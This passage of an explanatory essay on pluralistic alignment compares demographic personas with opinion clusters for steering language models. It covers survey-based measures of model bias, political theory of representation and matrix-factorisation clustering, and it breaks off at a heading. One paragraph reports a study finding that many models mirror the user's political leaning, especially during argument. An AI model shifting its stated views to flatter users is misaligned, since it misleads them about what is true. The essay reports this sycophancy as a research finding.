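# Whose perspectives a language model should represent: demographic groups, opinion clusters and the test of steerability

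## What it means for a model to represent people's views

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet, and then adjust it further, usually with the help of people who rate its answers. Users ask it about subjects on which people persistently disagree, such as abortion, gun control, religion and how much economic growth to give up for the environment. Any answer to such a question is closer to some people's views than to others'. Researchers in pluralistic alignment, a branch of AI research, want models to reflect this disagreement instead of averaging it away, so they need some way to define whose views those are. One approach groups people by demographic attributes such as age, race or party, while a rival approach groups them only by the opinions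 they give.

A single survey question can illustrate most of the ideas needed to compare a model's answers with people's views. In 2025 the Korea Environment Institute asked 3,008 South Koreans, among other things, whether environmental protection or economic growth should come first. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) put the same choice to GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, 80 times. They varied the order of the two positions and didn't tell the model whom to answer as.

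| Who answers | Environment first | Growth first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Koreans aged 19–29 | 51% | 49% |
| Koreans aged 60 and over | 81% | 19% |
| All respondents | 68% | 32% |
| GPT-6-sol, no instructions about identity | 100% | 0% |

(The human figures come from the survey's own questionnaire, whose answers Jang and colleagues converted into these two positions, so a difference of a few points would mean little. These differences are much larger than that.)

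The table largely settles the factual question of whose view the model expresses here. GPT-6-sol gives the majority answer of every group in the survey, but far more consistently than the people in any group do. The closest group is people with at most a middle-school education, 87% of whom put the environment first, and it would be odd to conclude that the model expresses their view in particular.

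Perhaps the model should express the majority's view, the user's own, or both positions with the reasons for each. Someone convinced that the environment should come first may see nothing wrong with the bottom row. Survey data cannot settle whose view the model should express, but it can inform the decision. For example, we need to know that a third of the country disagrees before we can object that the model leaves them out.

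A *perspective* is the pattern of judgments that a person or group gives on contested questions, such as the Korean item. The *human reference* is the set of people whose recorded judgments decide whether a model has represented a perspective correctly. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue in their survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, that a claim about pluralism has no definite meaning until its author names this reference, which may be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. A model that put the environment first 68% of the time would exactly match Korean respondents as a whole but be 17 percentage points off for those in their twenties.

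*Default behaviour* is how a model answers when nobody has specified a perspective, as in the bottom row. A *persona* is the description or representation of a person or group that a model is told or trained to answer as. Jang and colleagues' least detailed persona was one line giving sex, age band, education and region, and their most detailed added an occupation, a household and a short life story. Researchers can also learn a persona from the answers of like-minded people, without listing any attributes.

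*Steering* means changing a model's answers toward a chosen perspective, and there are four main ways to do it. The first is to describe the persona in a prompt before the question. The second is to give in-context examples, which are sample questions and answers from the target person or group that the model can extrapolate from. The third is to replace the words of the prompt with learned input vectors, which are lists of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, but not the model itself, until the model gives the target's answers. The fourth is fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on the target's answers and so changes its internal weights.

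Two methods of steering a model can have similar effects on the topic of the examples they use but different effects on other topics. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tried three methods on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A written description of a free-market economist mostly changed the tone of the answers. Five right-leaning answers on economics, placed in the prompt, moved the model's answers to other economics questions 0.21 to the right on a scale of 0 to 1, as scored by an automated judge. Fine-tuning on 200 such answers moved them 0.26 to the right. On criminal justice, which none of the examples covered, the five examples moved the model slightly to the left (0.07), while fine-tuning moved it 0.28 to the right.

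### Three aims

Even when the human reference is fixed, it is unclear what the model should do with the disagreement within it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims, and most later work uses its names for them.

A model shows *Overton pluralism* when it gives all the reasonable answers to a question, either as a set or combined in one reply. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time.

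*Steerable pluralism* means that a model's response to a question faithfully reflects a specified attribute, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value.

*Distributional pluralism* means that, for any question, the model is as likely to give each answer as the people in the reference population are.

A model can meet any one of these on the Korean question and fail the others. A model that always replies with a fair paragraph on each position covers the range, but the reader learns nothing about the 68–32 split. If it returns the same two paragraphs when told to answer as a committed environmentalist, it also can't be steered. A model that answers "environment" 68 times in 100 and "growth" the other 32, whatever persona it receives, matches the national split. But any single user gets only one side, and a user who asks for the view of people in their twenties gets the wrong proportions.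 A model that answered "environment" 51% of the time when asked for the view of the young, 81% for the old and 100% otherwise would follow those two perspectives, but its default would match no group.

The real model did worse than any of these inventions. When Jang and colleagues gave GPT-6-sol full personas, those aged 19–29 put the environment first 83% of the time and those aged 60 and over 96%. So the answers moved with age, in the right direction, and missed both groups: they showed responsiveness without much fidelity, which is a distinction that any claim of steerability has to respect. (The forced choice between two positions gave the model no chance to show Overton pluralism, which needs longer replies.)

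Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that none of the aims removes the normative question. Overton pluralism requires somebody to decide what counts as reasonable, and a careless decision produces false balance. Steerable pluralism requires a list of permitted perspectives, and if the attributes on it are too broad, the model may stereotype the people they describe. Distributional pluralism gives common opinions more room than rare ones, even when the common ones are harmful, and it is far from obvious which population's opinions a general-purpose chatbot should match.

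Research has also covered the three kinds of pluralism unevenly. Wu and Bodhwani sorted the 29 papers that tied a stated aim to measured human judgments and found 18 tests of distributional pluralism, 16 of steerable pluralism and only four of Overton pluralism. They counted a paper more than once if it tested more than one combination. Most of the evidence therefore concerns how closely one set of answers resembles another, which requires a measure of distance.

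### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

*Total variation distance* (TV) is the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one answer distribution into another. To compute it, take the difference between the two distributions on each answer, ignore the signs, add up and halve:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

If 70% of a model's answers are "yes" and 30% are "no", while people split evenly, each proportion differs by 0.2. The distance between the two distributions is half the sum of these differences, which is also 0.2. This means 20 of every 100 model answers would have to change from "yes" to "no" to match the even split. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap.

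On the Korean question, GPT-6-sol's default is 0.32 from respondents as a whole, 0.19 from those aged 60 and over, and 0.49 from those aged 19–29. The two age groups are 0.30 apart, so the model is further from young Koreans than older Koreans are.

Comparing groups only by their majority answers can exaggerate their differences. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) used US surveys by the Pew Research Center and selected questions on which the majority answers of Democrats and Republicans fell on opposite sides of the scale. On many of these questions, the two parties' full distributions of answers were similar. For example, if one party splits 52–48 and the other 48–52, their majorities are opposed but the total variation distance between them is only 0.04. A model that always gave one answer for Democrats and the other for Republicans could match both majorities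 perfectly while badly misrepresenting both parties.

A model can match a population's overall distribution of answers while misrepresenting the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate this with an invented case in which two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, with 80% of the first group and 20% of the second saying yes. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second still produces 50% yes overall, so its TV distance from the population is zero, although its distance from each group is 0.6.

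Total variation also doesn't depend on the order of the answers. Suppose everyone in a survey answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale that ends in "not at all". A model that always answers "a fair amount" and one that always answers "not at all" are both at TV distance 1 from those people. For this reason, the best-known study of the subject used a different measure.

### The OpinionQA study

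In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tried to answer the factual question at scale by reusing opinion polls. Pollsters have already chosen the topics, tested the wording and recorded the answers of thousands of people whose demographics are known. From 15 polls of Pew's American Trends Panel, the researchers built OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as guns, privacy and personal relationships. It includes the distribution of answers for the American public and for 60 demographic groups within it.

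The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they took the probability that the model assigned to each answer letter, excluded refusals and rescaled the rest to sum to one. They compared this distribution with the human one using the 1-Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability has to move and how far along the scale it has to go. The agreement score for a question with N answers is 1 − W/(N − 1), where W is that distance, and the researchers averaged this score over questions. In the example above, "a fair amount" is one step from "a great deal" and scores 0.67, while "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0. With two answers, the Wasserstein and total variation distances are equal, so the score for GPT-6-sol on the Korean question would be 1 − 0.32, or 0.68.

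By this measure, all 60 groups resembled the American public more closely than any of the nine models did. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats agree with Republicans on climate change.

The lean depended on how developers had trained the model. Models trained only on internet text came closest to moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models with further training on human feedback came closest to liberal, well-educated and well-off people. The newest of these, text-davinci-003, scored 0.721 with liberals and 0.661 with the very conservative. All nine models were a poor match for people aged 65 and over, the widowed, Mormons, and people who often attend religious services. Santurkar and colleagues note that, according to OpenAI, almost none of the workers who supplied feedback for an earlier model were over 65. They do not say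 this is the cause, since the workers and data behind OpenAI's commercial models are not public.

Besides its lean, text-davinci-003 understated disagreement. On most questions it put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, including 99% approval of Joe Biden. A comparison of only the most common answers would have made it look like an excellent representative of Democrats, but Democrats disagree with each other much more than that. The lean also varied by topic, and on religion the model's answers were closer to those of conservatives.

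Santurkar and colleagues also tested whether prompting could make the models more representative. They took 500 especially contentious questions and steered the models toward 22 groups with three forms of prompt, which were an earlier survey question with the group's answer filled in, a short biographical statement, and an instruction to pretend to be a member. For each question they kept whichever form came closest to the group's real answers. This makes the models look easier to steer than they are in practice, because a user who doesn't already know the answers can't choose the best prompt this way. Even so, all but one of the models improved only modestly. They improved by similar amounts for most groups, so the groups that were badly represented at the start mostly stayed behind the others. The researchers also warned against treating the score as a target to maximise, since closer agreement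 with some groups would mean reproducing racist views.

### What later measurements have found

The political lean persists in newer models. Graham and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on nearly the same set of Pew questions and got scores of 0.717 for liberals, 0.660 for conservatives and 0.688 for the public overall, close to the figures for text-davinci-003. *POW* (2025) scored models on an economic and a social axis and also found that most were left and liberal by default, with GPT-5-mini among the furthest out. It reported that later models from most companies leaned further than earlier ones, but the trend is not smooth. On the economic axis, where negative numbers mean left, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro scored −6.6, Gemini 1.5 Pro −1.9 and Gemini 2.0 Flash −5.1.

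A model can lean one way on average without having an ideology. Reviewing earlier work, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) notes evidence that models favour particular policies but not enough evidence that they hold a consistent outlook across subjects. Models also differ in their defaults. In *MillStone* (2025), which tested models on controversial issues, the share of answers taking the same side on sanctuary cities ranged from 2.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 100% for Llama 3.1 405B. On each of 19 issues, more than 30% of Claude Opus 4's answers took neither side.

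A model's default opinions can also shift with the user. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested whether 13 models kept the same position with users of different leanings. The median model mirrored the user's leaning half the time under direct questioning and 79% of the time during an argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 21% to 87%. Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly kept their positions, so mirroring is avoidable, but for many models the "default opinion" is the one they express when the user hasn't revealed a leaning.

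The results also depend on the method of measurement. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites findings that models' survey answers depend strongly on the order and labels of the options, and that correcting for this pushes the answers toward an even spread. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares the distribution a model states in words for a group with the one implied by its internal probabilities, and finds that the two can disagree about the group's most likely answer. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-6-sol personas whether renewable energy or recycling should be developed first, and 12% chose renewables. When the same personas received the survey's original list of options, 94% did. The human figure was 51%. Yet across the seven questions that allow the comparison, the average distance from the public hardly changed, from 29 points with the forced choice to 31 with the original questionnaire. Such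 measurements are better evidence that a model is far from a population than of the direction in which it errs.

The lack of variety that Santurkar and colleagues noticed has not gone away. Across the eight Korean policy questions, GPT-6-sol's answers without a persona differed from the public's by an average of 41 percentage points, and on six questions they were unanimous or within one percentage point of unanimous. Telling the model that it was a Korean citizen reduced the gap to 39 points. Adding sex, age, education and region reduced it to 30, and with a full life story as well, the gap was 31.

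More than half of the net eleven-point gain from adding a one-line demographic persona comes from a single question, on climate strategy, where the share choosing the first position went from 1% to 89%, against a human figure of 70%. On housing policy, the same line moved the model from 49%, very near the human 53%, to 97%. A persona may only shift a model away from its default answers, without the model having learned anything accurate about the people described. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports similar evidence from Pew data. Replacing the entire demographic identity in the prompt with another one moved the model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and this small shift did not reliably bring them closer to the group named.

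## Defining a perspective by demographic group

A *demographic persona* pairs a combination of recorded attributes, such as "woman, aged 60 to 69, university graduate", with a target, which is the distribution of answers among the people who share those attributes. For a question x and attributes d, the target share of answer y is

P(y | x, d) = (people with attributes d who answer y) ÷ (people with attributes d who answer question x)

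On the survey question about the environment and growth, the target for the persona "Korean aged 19–29" is 51% for the environment and 49% for growth.

The target is the whole distribution because an average can hide most of what a group thinks. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, used data in which people of known gender, age, race and education rated the same texts on five-point scales. Four men and four women rated how offensive they found a Reddit comment about men legislating over women's bodies. Two of the men chose the second-mildest rating and the other two chose the middle one. Two of the women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle and one chose the top of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 1 both groups average 0.375, yet the total variation distance between them is 0.75. (With four people on each side, the difference could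 easily be chance.)

The definition determines only whose answers count. It doesn't imply that a group's members agree or that the attribute causes their opinions. A persona prompt can also name a community, a role, a culture or a chosen identity. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating communities, roles and cultures as ordinary demographic groups. People choose which online communities to join, and may join one because they already agree with its members. A role carries responsibilities that end when a person leaves it, so a nurse may judge a question about patient consent differently at work than when voting. Culture consists of shared practices and meanings, for which country is only a rough proxy.

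Identity differs from all of these because it depends on how people regard their own attributes. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, the political theorist Iris Marion Young notes that some women deny that being a woman is part of their identity, and that many French people are indifferent to being French. A survey still classifies the first group as women and the second as French.

Young also distinguishes an *aggregate* from a *social group*. An aggregate is a set of people whom an outsider lumps together by some attribute, like the smokers in an insurer's tables. The members of a social group have particular relations with each other and with outsiders, and those relations can bring the group into being. Young writes that before the British began to conquer New Zealand, nobody there thought of the Maori as a group, because people belonged to dozens or hundreds of groups with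 different lineages. A demographic group in a dataset is always an aggregate. It may also correspond to a social group, but this is much more plausible for Black Americans than for people aged 35 to 39, one of the age bands in Occhipinti and colleagues' data.

### The argument for demographic representation

Political theorists have long argued about whether a legislature should resemble the people it represents. Their work supplies the materials for an argument that a model should represent people by demographic group:

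1. Social position shapes experience, so people in different positions know different things about their society.
2. Dominant groups have excluded others from public decisions, and the excluded groups deserve a hearing.
3. Demographic attributes are public. Researchers can sample a group, auditors can check how well a model represents it, and its members can object.
4. Therefore, representation should be organised by these groups.

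I think most people who find demographic personas natural believe something like this. Each step faces a serious objection.

### Social position as a starting point

Young's evidence that position shapes experience is mostly about how separate constraints reinforce each other. She borrows the philosopher Marilyn Frye's comparison of oppression to a birdcage, whose wires together stop the bird from flying away though no single wire could. For example, employers design good jobs for people who can work at least forty hours a week all year. Women do most of the unpaid care, partly because their jobs tend to pay less than their partners'. They then earn less, depend on a partner's income, and risk poverty if the couple separates. People who live under such constraints learn things about them that others can easily miss.

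People in the same social position can disagree, which is an objection to defining a perspective by demographic group. Young accepts that members of a social group usually disagree widely about political ideology. She also says that people who try to define a common group identity tend to treat some members' experience as normal and silence the rest. Theorists call the underlying mistake *essentialism*, the assumption that all members of a group share an essential nature that nobody else has.

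Her reply depends on distinguishing three things that a representative might represent. An *interest* is something that affects how a person's life goes, such as the price of childcare. An *opinion* is a judgment about what should be done. A *social perspective* is the experience, history and social knowledge that come with a position in society. In the account of her view given in *Daily Dose of Young* (2008), a blog post that quotes her, a social perspective is a "starting point" for political thinking that doesn't determine where the thinking ends. (So it's not a perspective in the sense of a pattern of judgments, which is closer to what Young calls opinion.)

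An Illinois state commission on the status of women debated a sexual assault bill that, among other things, required an accused man to show that the woman had consented. Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, points out that the history of lynching, racism in the police and the different conviction rates of Black and white men make approving such a law more complicated for Black women. Two Black women could share these concerns and still disagree about the bill. The commission had one Black woman among its 16 members, and Mansbridge couldn't tell whether it had discussed the issue in any depth.

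Suppose a pollster had asked Black women whether they supported the bill, and 55% had said yes. A model could match this figure without mentioning lynching or the police. Another model could explain the concern well but put support at 80%. The first fits the definition of a demographic persona better, but the second better conveys what Young thinks the group shares. If what a group shares is a starting point, then the premise about experience mainly supports a model that raises the considerations people in that position would raise, which is closer to Overton pluralism. It gives much weaker support to a model that reproduces the group's percentages.

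### Which groups deserve a hearing

Everyone belongs to many groups, so choosing only a few to represent seems arbitrary. James Morone and Theodore Marmor made this objection in 1981 to a US law that required health boards to be broadly representative of their areas. They asked why nobody proposed representing left-handers or redheads, and whether Lithuanians should be represented.

Mansbridge thinks this question is fairly easy to answer once we separate two jobs of a democratic assembly. In *deliberation*, members try to work out which policies are good, so each group with relevant knowledge needs someone who can speak for it. Left-handers, for example, should have a voice in decisions about the design of surgical instruments. In *aggregation*, members settle conflicts of interest by voting, and each interest should carry weight in proportion to the number of people who have it. A right-handed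 politician can vote for left-handers' interests perfectly well if they can punish her at the next election.

Mansbridge proposes three questions to identify groups with a special claim to representatives of their own. What features of the current system have left the group with fewer representatives than chance would produce? Do its members consider themselves able to represent themselves? Is there evidence that dominant groups ever deliberately made it difficult or illegal for them to do so? A group with a history of being denied the vote easily qualifies. The claim rests on historical reasons, so it lapses once the barriers are gone.

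The exclusion criterion handles the example of redheads well, but it also rules out much of what researchers put in a persona. College graduates and 40-year-olds, for instance, have not been deliberately kept out of politics. There may be good reasons to check a model against these groups anyway, since a developer wants a product that works for people of all ages, but those reasons are unrelated to exclusion.

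Even a group with a strong claim to representation needs more than one person to speak for it. Mansbridge argues that disadvantaged groups often need representatives in proportion to their population, even though one speaker could in theory bring a group's knowledge into a deliberation, most importantly because their members disagree. She cites two Black members of Congress. William Gray withheld support from the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget because he chaired the House Budget Committee, and George Crockett condemned the State Department for refusing Yasser Arafat a visa. She thinks Congress represented African Americans far better with both men than it would have with only one. A model that gives one confident answer for "a Black American" similarly leaves out disagreement within the group.

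### Attributes that others can check

I think the strongest argument for defining perspectives by demographic group is that demographic attributes are public. A polling company can recruit 500 Black women, and an auditor can then compute how far a model's answers are from theirs. The women know that they belong to the group, so if someone claims that the model speaks for them, they can object that it misrepresents them. Wu and Bodhwani consider attributes most defensible for this use, defining and auditing a reference population, and least defensible as a guide to a standard group viewpoint.

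But an auditor needs categories with fixed boundaries, and Young argues that social groups have none. *Does Inclusion Require Democracy?*, a critique of Young that draws on Friedrich Hayek, similarly objects that she describes groups as fluid but recommends institutions that treat them as rigid. Official categories may also strengthen the divisions they record. Mansbridge (2023), in *"A Contingent 'Yes'" Revisited*, accepts Lisa Disch's point that representation partly creates the constituencies it claims to reflect.

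The best reply is that a category can be useful for checking a model even if it doesn't accurately describe the people in it. Researchers can let people choose more than one label, publish the disagreement within each group, and drop categories that prove irrelevant to a question. These steps don't remove the tension, but they make mistakes visible that would stay hidden if nobody specified which people the model was being compared with.

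Visible attributes can also make people less vigilant. Mansbridge cites a Black member of Congress who told the political scientist Carol Swain that his constituents were so loyal that he felt little pressure to perform. She expects competition to remedy this, since voters with several Black candidates can compare them, and she notes that some Black organisations opposed Clarence Thomas's nomination to the Supreme Court. A persona label can make readers complacent in the same way, because a table of answers headed "Black respondents" looks like evidence about Black people even when a model produced every row. Correcting that impression requires a comparison with real respondents.

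### Does resemblance amount to representation?

Even if we grant all three premises, it doesn't follow that a representative who resembles a group represents it. Hanna Pitkin's 1967 work is the standard source for the distinction between descriptive and substantive representation. In *descriptive* representation, the representative is like the people represented, for instance in race, sex or background. In *substantive* representation, the representative acts for them by advancing their interests. In the early 1970s, New Hampshire had more women legislators than any other state, but Irene Diamond found that most of them did not see themselves as acting for women. Swain concluded that more Black members of Congress would not necessarily mean more representation of Black people's tangible interests.

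Anne Phillips's contrast between a politics of ideas and a politics of presence explains why it might still matter that representatives resemble the people they represent. In a politics of ideas, voters choose between programmes and it makes no difference who carries them out, whereas in a politics of presence it matters who the representatives are. Phillips worries about relying on ideas alone because parties offer them in packages, which leave out concerns of people who had no part in putting them together.

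Mansbridge's "contingent yes" tries to say when presence is worth its costs. She agrees with the critics that substantive representation is the main test, and then identifies four contexts in which descriptive representation has particular value:

- Members of a group distrust outsiders, so they communicate better with a representative who shares their experience.
- Interests are *uncrystallized*, which means that an issue is too new for parties and candidates to have taken positions on it.
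- People have historically doubted the group's ability to rule, and seeing its members in office counters this.
- Past discrimination has left the group with little sense that the government is legitimate.

The evidence for the first context varies by group. Claudine Gay found that Black constituents were more likely to contact their representative if the representative was Black. Elizabeth Haynes repeated the study for women and found no such effect. For uncrystallized interests, Mansbridge relies on cases. In 1993 Senator Jesse Helms attached an amendment to an unrelated bill to renew a design patent that included the Confederate flag. Carol Moseley-Braun, the only Black senator, noticed it, objected and persuaded enough colleagues to defeat it. She had probably never mentioned the issue in a campaign. In 2023 Mansbridge judged that the four contexts still seemed relevant in most cases,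 but that Indigenous peoples with a treaty right to representation should have it regardless. Mansbridge (2015) also describes a drawback of descriptive representation in *Should Workers Represent Workers?*, which is that it draws citizens' attention to legislators' backgrounds and away from their ability and desire to make good policy.

Some standard objections to descriptive representation are weaker when applied to a language model. Mansbridge observes that Pitkin's case against it was aimed almost entirely at assemblies that are a random sample of the population, whose members might lack the skills to make law. A distribution of survey answers also comes from a sample of the population, but the respondents don't have to make law.

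The benefits weaken even more. Moseley-Braun noticed the flag because of her life experience, which a model told to answer as a Black woman lacks. Black constituents also have no reason to trust the model as one of their own. At best it can offer substantive representation, and whether it does is an empirical question.

Mansbridge values descriptive representatives most on new issues, where opinions haven't yet formed, but a demographic persona has answers to match only where researchers have already asked a question and recorded the responses. Wu and Bodhwani similarly point out that people giving feedback can't choose a view that nobody put among the options. The theory therefore gives strong reasons to include people from excluded groups among those who write the questions and judge the answers, but much weaker reasons to have a model speak in their place.

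### Intersections and empty cells

Young rejects the idea that gender, race and class are separate parts of a person's identity, like beads on a string, an image she takes from the philosopher Elizabeth Spelman. Evidence from the US Congress suggests that she is right. Black women there already belonged to a Black caucus and a women's caucus, but according to Mansbridge's 2023 article they still needed to create a Caucus on Black Women and Girls. This is a reason to define personas by combinations of attributes.

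Each added attribute multiplies the number of demographic combinations. Occhipinti and colleagues distinguish two genders, eight age bands, three races and three education levels, which makes 2 × 8 × 3 × 3 = 144 combinations. Their texts received about six ratings each on average, so for a typical text at least 138 of the 144 combinations have no raters and therefore no target distribution. For this reason, the researchers stopped at two attributes per persona.

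Opinion surveys collect more answers per question because everyone answers the same questions, but they still have too few respondents in each narrowly defined group. If the 3,008 respondents to the Korean survey were spread evenly over 144 demographic combinations, each would have about 21 people. When opinion is evenly split, an estimate from 21 people has a 95% margin of error of roughly 21 percentage points. Real populations are spread much less evenly, so the rarest combinations would have almost no respondents.

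The usual solution is to assume that the effects of attributes add up. An analyst estimates one effect for age and another for ethnicity from the whole sample, then adds both to the overall average to predict the figure for a combination of the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of all people pick some answer, and that the figure is two points higher among older people and one point lower in a certain ethnic group. The prediction for older members of that group is 11%. If the true figure is 14%, the remaining three points are an *interaction*, an effect of the combination rather than of either attribute alone. Adding up effects is the string of beads in statistical form, so it would be useful to know how large its errors are.

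*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) provides some evidence from HUMAINE, a project in which 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 language models. Each participant chose a topic, chatted with two anonymous models at once and then picked the better one or declared a tie. The researchers recruited people in 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation in each country. Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over.

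These rankings are based on the assumption that the effects of attributes are additive. To test this, Petrova and colleagues measured how often people in each pair of groups declared a tie. They then split the variation between pairs into the part explained by the separate attributes and the remainder, which they assigned to interactions.

| Pair of attributes | US: share of variation due to interaction | US: largest interaction | UK: share of variation due to interaction | UK: largest interaction |
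| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age and politics | 7.0% | 0.9 points | 35.2% | 3.6 points |
| Age and ethnicity | 41.3% | 2.0 points | 28.9% | 2.3 points |
| Politics and ethnicity | 40.7% | 1.9 points | 49.7% | 8.5 points |

These large percentages are shares of a small total. In the US, no combination of attributes moved the tie rate by more than two points from what the separate attributes predict, and chance could explain much of that difference. Petrova and colleagues describe the US estimates as stable because every cell has at least 170 observations, but with a tie rate of about 10%, a cell of that size has a standard error of 2.3 points. The UK estimates are even less certain. The cell for Black supporters of Reform UK has 26 observations, which gives a standard error of nearly six points.

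I would not conclude much about intersections from this. Tie rates measure how decisive people are, and two groups could be equally decisive while preferring opposite models. Demographic effects may also combine quite differently for chatbot preferences than for opinions about policing or abortion. HUMAINE does show how quickly the data become sparse when groups are combined. Although the dataset is large, the median cell for a combination of age, ethnicity and politics has 105 observations, and 47% of these cells have fewer than 100. Petrova and colleagues decided against modelling such three-way combinations because doing so would risk fitting noise.

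Statisticians can stabilise estimates for small cells with *partial pooling*, which moves each cell's estimate toward those of larger groups, especially when the cell contains few people. This is often sensible, but for the rarest combinations the target then comes mostly from assuming that they resemble everyone else, an assumption that someone asking for an intersectional persona doubts. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state their pooling assumptions and report cell sizes, so that readers can at least tell which targets come from people and which from the statistical model.

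### Is party a demographic attribute?

Party affiliation technically fits the definition, since Petrova and colleagues record it just as they record age and ethnicity, and "Democrat" refers to a set of people with a distribution of answers. But people join or support a party at least partly because they agree with it, so a persona defined by party already contains some of the opinions it is supposed to help us find.

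In Young's terms, a political party is an *association*, which people form on purpose to achieve particular objectives, whereas social groups emerge from how people interact. The distinction isn't perfect, because party affiliation can reflect a shared history as well as a set of opinions. Mansbridge, for example, cites research that Black voters in the US commit almost uniformly to whichever party or candidate most supports racial reform.

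Party affiliation fits the first two premises of the argument for demographic representation poorly. Being a Democrat may shape which news a person reads, but much of the influence runs from opinion to party. Supporters of a major party are also hardly excluded from a system that parties run. Party fits the third premise better than almost any other attribute, because parties publish programmes and employ people to object to misrepresentation.

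Party affiliation also tends to predict opinions well. Mansbridge reports research on US legislators in which party predicted positions on several feminist issues better than gender did, although gender had an independent effect. We should expect this if party affiliation is partly an opinion, so it is little evidence for using demographic groups as such. If a study finds that "demographics" predict people's views, party may explain much of the result, and the study should report the figures with and without party.

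A rough test for borderline attributes is whether someone could lose the attribute just by changing their mind. This is true of being a Republican but not of being 60. Religion falls in between, because people can lose their faith but usually acquire it from their families. The more easily people can lose an attribute by changing their minds, the more a persona built on it groups them by what they think.

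Defining perspectives by party also misses some differences that gender and race can capture. Mansbridge's examples of uncrystallized issues include sexual harassment and violence against women, on which the two main US parties had not developed opposing positions when she was writing in 1999. The legislators who raised these issues were usually women, and party would have been a poor predictor of who raised them.

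## Defining a perspective by shared opinions

Grouping people by party already sorts them partly by what they think. A more direct method ignores attributes and compares people's answers. An *opinion cluster* is a set of people an algorithm has grouped together because they answered questions similarly. A persona can represent such a cluster instead of an age band or a race.

*The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas* (Li, Peris and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea in full. It uses a version of the OpinionQA data, which Santurkar and colleagues assembled from Pew's polls, with 18,339 people and 1,476 questions. The method describes each person by a short list of numbers, sorts the lists into clusters, and trains a small network to turn any list into an input that steers a language model.

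### From answers to vectors

The researchers first converted each answer into a number from 0 to 1. If the options are "worry a lot", "worry a little" and "not worry at all", they become 0, 0.5 and 1. The researchers then put the numbers into a table, or matrix, with a row for each person and a column for each question.

This matrix has large gaps. Each of the 15 polls had its own pool of participants and about 100 questions, so someone who took only one poll answered roughly 7% of all the questions.

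*Matrix factorisation* is a way to fill the gaps. Online shops use it to recommend products to a customer from the ratings of customers with similar tastes. It gives each person i a vector uᵢ, which here is a list of 16 numbers, and each question j a vector qⱼ of the same length. To predict a person's answer to a question, multiply the matching numbers in the two vectors and add up the results. This sum is the *inner product*, written uᵢ · qⱼ. Training searches for the vectors whose inner products come closest to the answers that people actually gave:

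minimise over all uᵢ and qⱼ: Σ (uᵢ · qⱼ − rᵢⱼ)²

Here rᵢⱼ is person i's answer to question j, and the sum includes only the questions each person answered. The computer starts from arbitrary vectors and adjusts them many times, reducing the total error a little each time. Together, the vectors contain about 317,000 numbers. Even if each person had answered only 100 questions, there would be 1.8 million answers to reproduce, so the vectors have to capture patterns that many people share.

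In a toy example, three people are each represented by two numbers. Question 1 has the vector (1, 0) and question 2 has (0, 1).

| Person | Vector | Predicted answer to question 1 | Predicted answer to question 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Suppose B never answered question 2. The method fills the gap with 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

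The method needs more than B's answer to question 1 to find that 0.2, because the vector (1, 0) gives no weight to a person's second number. Suppose B answered 0.5 to a third question, whose vector is (0.5, 0.5). Then B's second number, x, must satisfy 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5x = 0.5, so x = 0.2. The third question's vector comes mostly from other people's answers. A filled-in answer is therefore a guess about one person, based on that person's other answers and on how such answers are related among other people.

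### From vectors to clusters

To group the people, Li and colleagues applied *K-means* to their vectors. This algorithm starts with k provisional centres, where the researcher chooses k. It assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until nobody changes cluster. With k = 2 in the toy case, A and B end up together and C is alone. The centre of A and B is the average of their vectors:

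((0.9 + 0.8) ÷ 2, (0.1 + 0.2) ÷ 2) = (0.85, 0.15)

This centre predicts the answers 0.85 and 0.15, which neither A nor B gave.

Li and colleagues had to choose the number of clusters, k. Adding clusters nearly always improves the fit, up to the point where everyone has their own. For different values of k, they therefore replaced each person's vector with the centre of that person's cluster and recalculated the error. They chose six clusters by the *elbow rule*, which is to stop where the error curve bends and further clusters bring little improvement. Locating the bend takes judgment, and predictions kept improving up to 50 clusters, the largest number in their results.

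### From clusters to a steered model

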